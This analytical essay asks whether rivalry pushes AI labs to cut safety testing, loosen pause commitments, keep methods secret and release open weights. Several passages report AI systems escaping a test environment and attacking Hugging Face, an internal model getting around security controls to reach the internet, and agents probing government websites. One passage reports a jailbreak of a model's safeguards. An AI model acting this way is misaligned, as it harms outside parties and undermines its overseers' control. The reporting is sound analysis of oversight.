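*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the basic idea some support. Human players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a race that lasted at least five rounds and could then end at any time. Their unsafe choices depended more on their position in the race than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. That fits the claim that rivalry drives haste, but it fits less well with the models' assumption that people weigh the level of risk. The risk also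 fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment didn't test how people treat a disaster that would hurt everyone.

The best evidence that competition pushes real labs to take more risk than they want would be a lab that cut time-consuming precautions when a rival got close and restored them when its lead grew, without changing its view of the danger. The evidence would be stronger still if the lab cut only the precautions that customers don't notice. A lab's public support for binding rules is weaker evidence, because an established company might also want rules that keep out newcomers.

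The models of competition would be less credible if labs with long leads were no more careful than labs with short ones, or if a lab kept all its precautions while rivals overtook it. A lab that refused to slow down even after verifying that its rivals had done so would be a clearer counterexample, because its leaders might think the danger is small and take the same risks without any competition. To make these comparisons, researchers would need to know how far ahead each lab believed it was at the time. Public benchmarks are a poor guide to that because they leave out unreleased AI systems.

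## What has rivalry done to testing and release?

Since ChatGPT's launch, frontier labs have shortened some safety tests, published some system cards late and weakened promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused or delayed some of their own training. Rivalry could explain why the labs rushed and why the pauses were short. But the labs usually had other reasons too, and they rarely publish the internal schedules that would show which mattered most.

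### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester thought OpenAI should have been getting more cautious instead.

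OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework.

The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat overstates the change. OpenAI spent those six months improving the model's behaviour as well as testing it, whereas the figure of a few days covers testing alone. Software can also ask and mark a set of questions overnight, which people once had to do by hand. But a week is too short to find some dangers. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only two months into the tests.

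OpenAI would probably have tested for longer without rivals. It had no close competitor when it was testing GPT-4, and by April 2025 it had several. But this compares only two points, and OpenAI had also gained two years of practice, which could have made its testing more efficient. Its testing schedules would be better evidence. If testers had less time whenever a competitor was about to launch, and more when none was, efficiency could not explain the pattern.

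### System cards that arrived late

Google opened a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. British lawmakers complained that the card lacked detail and accused Google of breaking a promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers had promised to report publicly on their models' risks and on any outside testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had earlier described the March release as experimental, although the public could already use the model, and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

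Other labs also released models in 2025 without safety documentation at launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August, though an adviser to the company said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

Publishing a model card late matters less than testing a model late, but outsiders can't tell which has happened until the card appears. Rivalry explains Google's late card less well than it explains OpenAI's testing times. Google published Gemini 3's model card at launch that November, when competition was at least as intense as it had been in March. Google might have launched the Gemini 2.5 preview later if it had not been chasing OpenAI, but it could have finished the card in time if it had made the card a condition of release.

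### OpenAI's code red and the pace of releases

In early December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, much as Google had done after ChatGPT appeared. He postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the extra resources had helped but were not why the model came out that week.

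Rivalry clearly caused the code red, since Altman was responding to Google's progress, but it is much less clear that the code red made OpenAI less safe. The projects Altman is known to have postponed were commercial, the employees who asked for a delay reportedly wanted to improve the model, and OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5.2 the day it released the model.

In the month before the code red, xAI, Google and Anthropic released new flagship models within eight days of one another. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes similarly rapid launches across the industry in 2026 and growing unease about them among the public and the labs' own staff.

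Frequent releases can still be careful, because a small update may add few new dangers. But they make long tests a serious commercial disadvantage. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 within about 50 days. If it had tested each one for six months, it would have been selling a model several versions behind the one its researchers were using. A company without competitors could save up its improvements for one release a year, test them together, and lose few customers.

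### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at given levels of danger. OpenAI revised its version, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The Decoder notes that this came shortly after the reports of shorter testing. In the revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

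One new clause deals with competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it would have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- announce the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

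OpenAI presented this as a response to changes in the field, and the idea behind it is sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's model blocks 99% of requests for help with a weapon and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. Anyone determined to get help will go to the rival, so OpenAI's strictness prevents less harm than before but still annoys legitimate users whose requests are blocked by mistake.

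The same example shows the clause's weakness. OpenAI could reduce its own figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also meet the condition on overall risk more easily, because the rival had already made the help available. If every careful lab adopted this clause, the least careful lab would determine how far the others could lower their standards. The requirement to announce any adjustment is the most useful of the four, since it would let outsiders see that rivalry had lowered a standard.

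Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In the original version, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) replaced that version in February, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Semafor reported that the new policy dropped the promise to pause and allowed more flexible responses.

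Anthropic gave rivalry as its reason. It argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and responsible ones "would lose their ability to do safety research". PC Gamer quotes that passage and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

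Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has new sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review, and an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". TIME reported that Anthropic now promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. So Anthropic has committed to being more cautious when it is ahead, like the leader in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the appendix.

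No other lab that loosened its precautions blamed its competitors as openly. That explanation calls for some caution, because it is more flattering than saying that customers wanted the model or that the lab couldn't build the safeguards in time. The employee who led Anthropic's revision had been pushing for it for about a year and felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Anthropic might have dropped those requirements even without competitors, but it probably would not have dropped its promise to pause, at least not for the reason it gave. It could show that competition was the reason by restoring the promise if its rivals accepted the same one.

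### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers reward successful attempts. Liu (2026), in the Chinese report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, says the pause covered the newest models intended for release and lasted two weeks. OpenAI had resumed some of the work by then, but its largest planned run was still on hold.

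ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) links the pause to an incident in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models escaped the test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that the models compromised parts of its own systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed three intrusions by its own models in July.

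OpenAI suspected that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. It confirmed this on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines the level as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI wanted its new monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it covered. With a fixed number of chips, that means about a sixth less of the training or testing being monitored. Liu points out that investors were also disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion in a quarter, while Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion.

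Altman said the pause would affect later models and that he still expected to release new ones soon. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September. Some sceptics Liu quoted thought the pause was marketing. Others wondered whether labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

OpenAI then paused again. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the pause to an internal model that got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The pause became public on or soon after 25 September, hours after OpenAI had disclosed separate incidents. In those, agents searching US government websites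 over the summer had behaved unexpectedly, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted the pause as the second in three months.

When training resumed, OpenAI ran it without live internet access and with a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing it. The company hoped this documentation would eventually become as rigorous as the safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) used in aviation or nuclear power.

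The length of OpenAI's pauses is better evidence about rivalry than the fact that it paused, since almost any company would stop for a while after its software attacked another business, if only on its lawyers' advice. Each pause lasted two weeks or less for most of the work, during a period when, by Amodei's account, American labs were rarely more than a few months apart. Siddiqui reports that Altman had told staff at a meeting in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, which suggests he expected stopping alone to put the company at some disadvantage. Lotz says both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged such disadvantages.

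The September training pause may have cost OpenAI less than it seemed. Earlier that month, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If the chips idled by the pause could serve those customers instead, OpenAI would have recovered some of that cost.

Without rivals, OpenAI would probably have paused in both cases and might have paused for longer. The conditions it set for restarting would be good evidence of whether competitors influenced its timing. A lab that writes down its conditions in advance and waits until it meets them isn't letting competitors decide when it restarts, but one that picks a date and then sees how many precautions it can finish by then might be.

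### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model without a comparable accident to explain the decision. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had moved it from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects that included alignment.

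Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei calling the six-week pause "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals were rarely more than a few months behind. One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks tuning them anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was a sacrifice, whatever the timing of the run. A third thought that an employee would expose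 a fake pause.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85, according to Parekh, a newsletter writer who cites Reuters. If traders had expected Anthropic to lose its position over the six weeks, the price should have fallen. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a stock that had fallen below its $83 offer price the week before.

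Anthropic's lead may have made the delay easier. Lotz describes the company as at the forefront of development, and in its February policy the company had promised to be more cautious in that position. So the delay is also consistent with the idea that how careful a lab can be depends on its rivals. A lab that was behind and still chose to wait would be a better counterexample.

Amodei's writing gives some idea of how much longer Anthropic might have waited without rivals. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He said coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic took six weeks on its own, so if Amodei meant what he wrote, he wanted roughly 9 to 17 times as long as he felt able to take. But a chief executive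 risks little by wishing for a slowdown that others would have to join, and he also called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared that authoritarian states would get ahead.

### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, put Anthropic's measures into a model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that delaying the training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay.

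The figure is so small because Anthropic is delaying a run without stopping research. Its staff and their AI agents can keep improving training methods in December and apply what they learn to the model they start training in January. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again to each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

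| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
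| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

Even a 60-day wait causes a delay of only about four months, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's longer estimates also assume that the rule covers every small improvement, which is generous, since Anthropic's experiment covers only models that advance the frontier. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so neither is independent evidence for the other. Lifland also says the uncertainty around the medians is high.

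In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström changed the slower speed from 50 to 85.

These calculations measure only time. If Anthropic uses six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, or to keep that model from deceiving its developers, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days. Nobody outside the company can check this yet. The estimates suggest that Anthropic gave up little of its lead, and a lab under heavy competitive pressure would be most willing to take precautions that give up so little.

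### Models that employees consider unsafe to release

A lab can withhold a model from customers and still use it for research. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Each company had models far more powerful than its public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

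OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

"Many employees" is imprecise, and worried staff are more likely than contented ones to speak to a reporter. But Anthropic's announcement six days later that it would hold the models back from general release fits the account. A lab thinking only about next quarter's sales would have released them.

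Rivalry may also partly explain this restraint. A model that does good research is valuable to a lab even without customers, and keeping it private prevents competitors from studying its outputs. Labs could therefore become slower to release models while racing just as hard to build them. An outsider would need to know whether the lab also restricted its own researchers' use of the model to tell caution from strategy. Anthropic's 14-day wait briefly restricts this internal use.

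### Attempts to bind every lab

A lab that slows down alone may only let others pass it, so the companies have also discussed slowing down together. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the others needed cooperation from rivals or governments.

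Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed by that night. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells the hardware for training runs, so it would lose sales if labs ran fewer of them.

The companies could easily agree in public because none of them had to slow down until the rest did. A real agreement could also run into competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

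The government became involved on 29 September, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

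On that timetable, the companies will hire auditors a month before there is a common standard to audit against. The deadline may also change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, the labs that have moved furthest, because outside evaluators already work at both. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangements at OpenAI. The accord is a bigger change for companies that had not yet let outsiders in.

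None of the accord's steps with a deadline limits how quickly a company may train a more capable model, but the accord could make such a limit easier to agree on later. A lab that doubts its rivals' promises has a reason to keep racing, and an auditor they all trust could remove some of that doubt. The accord's main weaknesses are that a company could withdraw and that no Chinese developer has signed.

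OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit on capability based partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

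A limit on pretraining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be harder to argue about than a safety case. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could still cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would score badly on ordinary text but be almost as useful as any other. Pachocki himself noted that the measure is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues would welcome the limit but prefer other methods, such as capping the computing power labs can use for AI research.

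Amodei and OpenAI now both want governments to help, and Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would let officials block the training or release of a dangerous model. Such rules would also provide the missing evidence on whether competition sets the labs' pace. If the labs slow down once an auditor has confirmed that their competitors are doing the same, fear of those competitors probably kept them from slowing down sooner. Labs that still find reasons not to slow down may have wanted to go this fast regardless of their competitors.

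## Is commercial competition the cause?

Competition for customers became much fiercer after November 2022, but three other pressures on the labs also grew. Frontier models became far more expensive to train and more useful to criminals, and governments started to treat them as a matter of national security. Each of these pressures could make a lab more secretive or more dependent on investors. But the four explanations lead to different predictions about when labs would change, which would change most and what they would withhold.

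| Explanation | When changes should come | Where they should be largest | What labs should withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial competition | After a rival's successful product | Labs that earn money from the model itself | Anything that helps rivals, even if it is harmless |
| Cost of computing power | Gradually, as training costs rise | Organisations without data centres or rich backers | Nothing in particular |
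| Fear of misuse | When models gain dangerous abilities | The most dangerous models and subjects | Weights and dangerous findings |
| Government pressure | After an order, a law or a contract | The country or lab concerned | Whatever the government wants restricted |

### Rising costs came first

Competition for customers does less than cost to explain why universities fell behind companies in frontier AI research. Companies were already producing nearly all of the largest models by 2021, and in 2019 OpenAI took investors' money to pay for computing, before it had a product to sell. Both changes came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have caused them.

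High costs do not by themselves make researchers secretive. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost billions of dollars, and physicists publish its results for anyone to read. Governments paid for it, and nobody has to earn the money back by selling the discoveries. Meta is a closer comparison. *Old Moats for New Models*, a chapter by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the retail price of the chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 at about $10 billion. Meta still gave away the weights of Llama 3.1, which it trained on some of those chips.

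Cost and competition are hard to separate completely. A lab that has borrowed or raised billions loses more if a published paper helps a rival undercut it, and each lab's larger training run pushes its rivals to spend more. But training costs had been more than doubling every year since 2016, so rivalry over chatbots did not start the increase.

### What labs withheld for fear of misuse

OpenAI expected to cut back on publishing long before it had commercial rivals. It wrote in its April 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. Still, OpenAI published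 a paper on the model at the start. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model's weights in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Meta was similarly cautious with OPT, a family of language models it announced in spring 2022. It described their design and training data and released the logbooks its engineers kept during training, but did not make the weights of the largest model public. Azoulay and colleagues think Meta was probably worried about misuse.

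Meta withheld only the weights of OPT, which fits a fear of misuse, because a criminal could use the weights immediately but would learn little from the engineers' logbook. A rival with its own data centre could learn a great deal from that logbook. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method as well as its weights a year later, it was protecting the information most useful to rivals.

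OpenAI's treatment of old models also suggests that misuse was not its only concern. It did not release another language model's weights until August 2025, when it published two models trained for open release. It still kept GPT-3 closed, although the model was five years old and releasing it would have given criminals nothing new, because anyone could already download much better ones. Competition does not fully explain this either, since GPT-3 could hardly have helped a rival by then. OpenAI may have worried about copyright claims over the training data, or may not have thought the release worth the work.

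Fear of misuse better explains how people handled new findings in cryptography in late 2026 than commercial competition does. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. One contained a new attack that an internal Claude model had found. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack did not break the US lattice standards. That week, US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods because of separate discoveries about the cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that those discoveries remained unpublished, though officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

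Publishing an attack that leaves the standards intact gives cryptographers time to strengthen them, while publishing an attack on systems already in use could help thieves before the owners replace those systems. If the aim had been only to impress customers, there would have been as much reason to publish the second kind of attack as the first.

### Why patents protect drugs better than AI models

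Economists use the term appropriability for an inventor's ability to keep the returns from an invention. A patent increases it by giving the inventor exclusive rights, usually for 20 years from filing, in exchange for a public description. A drug company can therefore patent a molecule, publish research on it and still stop rivals from selling it.

Google filed its first patent application for the transformer on 23 May 2017, according to the European Patent Office's record of one of the applications, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (2023). Google published the design the following month in *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. The US patent office granted one of the resulting patents, Gomez, Jones and colleagues' *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (2020), on 21 July 2020.

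OpenAI and many others built their language models on transformers anyway. 许 quotes Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, as saying that nobody pays Google for the technology. He calls the paper a classic cautionary tale.

Azoulay and colleagues give two reasons why patents protect AI poorly. Much machine-learning research may count as an abstract concept, which patent law does not protect, and the field advances faster than patent offices grant patents. Google received its transformer patent in July 2020, more than three years after its first filing. In that time, OpenAI went from having no GPT model to having GPT-3.

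Copying is also harder to detect in AI than in pharmaceuticals. A chemist can test a rival's pill for a patented molecule, but an AI developer can rarely tell from a model's answers how a rival trained it.

Secrecy works better. A lab can keep its weights, data preparation and tuning methods private, and Azoulay and colleagues point out that people learn much of the skill through practice. Employees take some of this knowledge with them when they leave, so a secret usually gives a lab only a temporary advantage.

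Keeping an idea secret, even temporarily, can be worth more to a company than publishing it. Suppose an idea earns a company $100 million a year while no one else uses it, and $20 million a year once rivals copy it. A drug company with a strong patent can publish the idea and still earn $100 million a year, but an AI company without a strong patent loses $80 million a year by publishing, so a six-month delay is worth $40 million. If the company has no product yet, the idea may earn nothing either way, so publishing it to attract recruits is an easy choice.

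Patent protection for AI was weak both before and after ChatGPT, so it cannot explain why labs became more secretive in 2023. But it helps explain why competition led to secrecy in AI, while drug companies, which also compete fiercely, can publish much more.

### Why a follower gives away what a leader sells

Competition can also make a company more open. A company with the best model can charge a high price for it, but one with the fifth-best model gives up little revenue by making it free, and may earn more from its other products.

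Suppose a cloud company could make $200 million a year by selling access to a mediocre model. If it gives the weights away instead, customers rent another $1 billion of its computing power to run the model. At a 30% profit margin, that earns the company $300 million, so it does better by giving the model away. If it later builds the best model and could make $4 billion a year from access, it should keep that one closed.

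In this example, computing power is what economists call a complementary asset, something a company needs to make money from an invention. Azoulay and colleagues list six for AI: computing power, systems for serving models to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and user feedback. They argue that a few large companies will probably control these assets, so open weights alone will not create many competitors at the frontier. They make a similar point about insulin, a market that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate through their brands and distribution more than two decades after patents on the formulations expired.

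The chapter suggests that the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant. Such a company could use outsiders' improvements in its own products, sell services built on its open model, influence industry standards and attract researchers who want others to use their work. Google did something similar with Android, the phone software it gave to manufacturers.

### Meta and Llama

The giant Azoulay and colleagues had in mind was Meta, which offered the weights of the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted them online. Start-ups and academic groups based 30% of the large language models they introduced by the end of that year on Llama or two of its descendants. But customers continued to adopt closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which supports the chapter's argument that weights are only part of what a company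 needs.

Meta released Llama 2 that July on terms that allowed most businesses to use it. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg explained that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue. Google had a similar advertising business and faced the same shock from ChatGPT, yet it kept its best models closed. One difference is that Google also had a cloud division that could sell access to them.

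The chapter warned that Meta might change the terms if openness conflicted with its wider goals. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta released the first Muse model without releasing its weights. By then it was spending heavily to catch up with the leaders, so it had more to gain from a model it could sell.

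Safety may have contributed to the decision, but the first Muse model seems very unlikely to have been too dangerous to release. In December, Amazon gave away the weights of Ergo, which scores as high as the best closed model of June.

### Open weights in China, France and the United States

Competition does not always lead to secrecy. Chinese labs face many domestic rivals, yet many of China's best models have open weights. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes the market for open models as far more crowded than the closed market, which has four substantial providers.

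| Developer | Open model | How the developer can still earn money |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen | Cloud services and closed versions of some large models |
| DeepSeek (China) | R1 | Access to models that it hosts itself |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Subscriptions and hosted access |
| Mistral (France) | Large 4 | Services for businesses and governments that want control of their systems |
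| Amazon (United States) | Ergo | Cloud services and chips |

Chinese developers have extra reasons to release weights. A foreign company may be unwilling to send confidential data to a server in China but willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. The customer then also supplies the chips, which American export controls have made scarce in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave different reasons in 2024, saying that keeping a model closed would protect a lead only briefly and that openness attracted talented people. Yann LeCun used to make a similar argument at Facebook.

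Moonshot's decision looks most like a response to rivals. It kept its early models closed and began releasing the weights of its main models in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. It now releases open models frequently. Tunguz (2026) notes that Moonshot shipped Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, and that Alibaba previewed a model almost as large three days later. Moonshot has no large cloud business to support its open releases, and anyone with enough chips can host its models and compete with it. It fits the cloud company example less well than any other company in the table.

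Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, presenting it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of Amazon's coding tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic and hosts Claude on its cloud, so it can profit whether customers choose Ergo or Claude.

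None of this restores the openness of the 2010s. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with enough information about its training data to meet the usual definition of open source.

### How far open models are behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of benchmark scores to measure the gap in days between open and closed models. For each open model, he counted back from the date its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

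| Open model | Lag when its weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | n/a |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | n/a |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | n/a |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 177 days |

The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was therefore about three months behind in early December, and the best American open model was about six months behind. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The measure also excludes models that the closed labs have not released.

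Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, so the three-month figure may understate the lag.

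A lead of a few months can still support a large business because the closed labs keep renewing that lead. Many customers will pay for the best model on their hardest tasks and move routine work to cheaper ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability. Free models can also push down the leaders' prices. Kahn reported in June that Microsoft, worried about the pricing power of OpenAI and Anthropic, was considering hosting DeepSeek's models. This price pressure gives the leaders a strong reason to keep their newest methods secret, since anything they publish could soon improve a free competitor.

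### What governments changed

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In November 2026 it extended the controls to chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this remote access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The controls affect how quickly Chinese labs can develop models, but they do not explain why OpenAI and Google stopped describing their methods in 2023, since no US rule required them to stop.

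The government intervened much more directly in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees too, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

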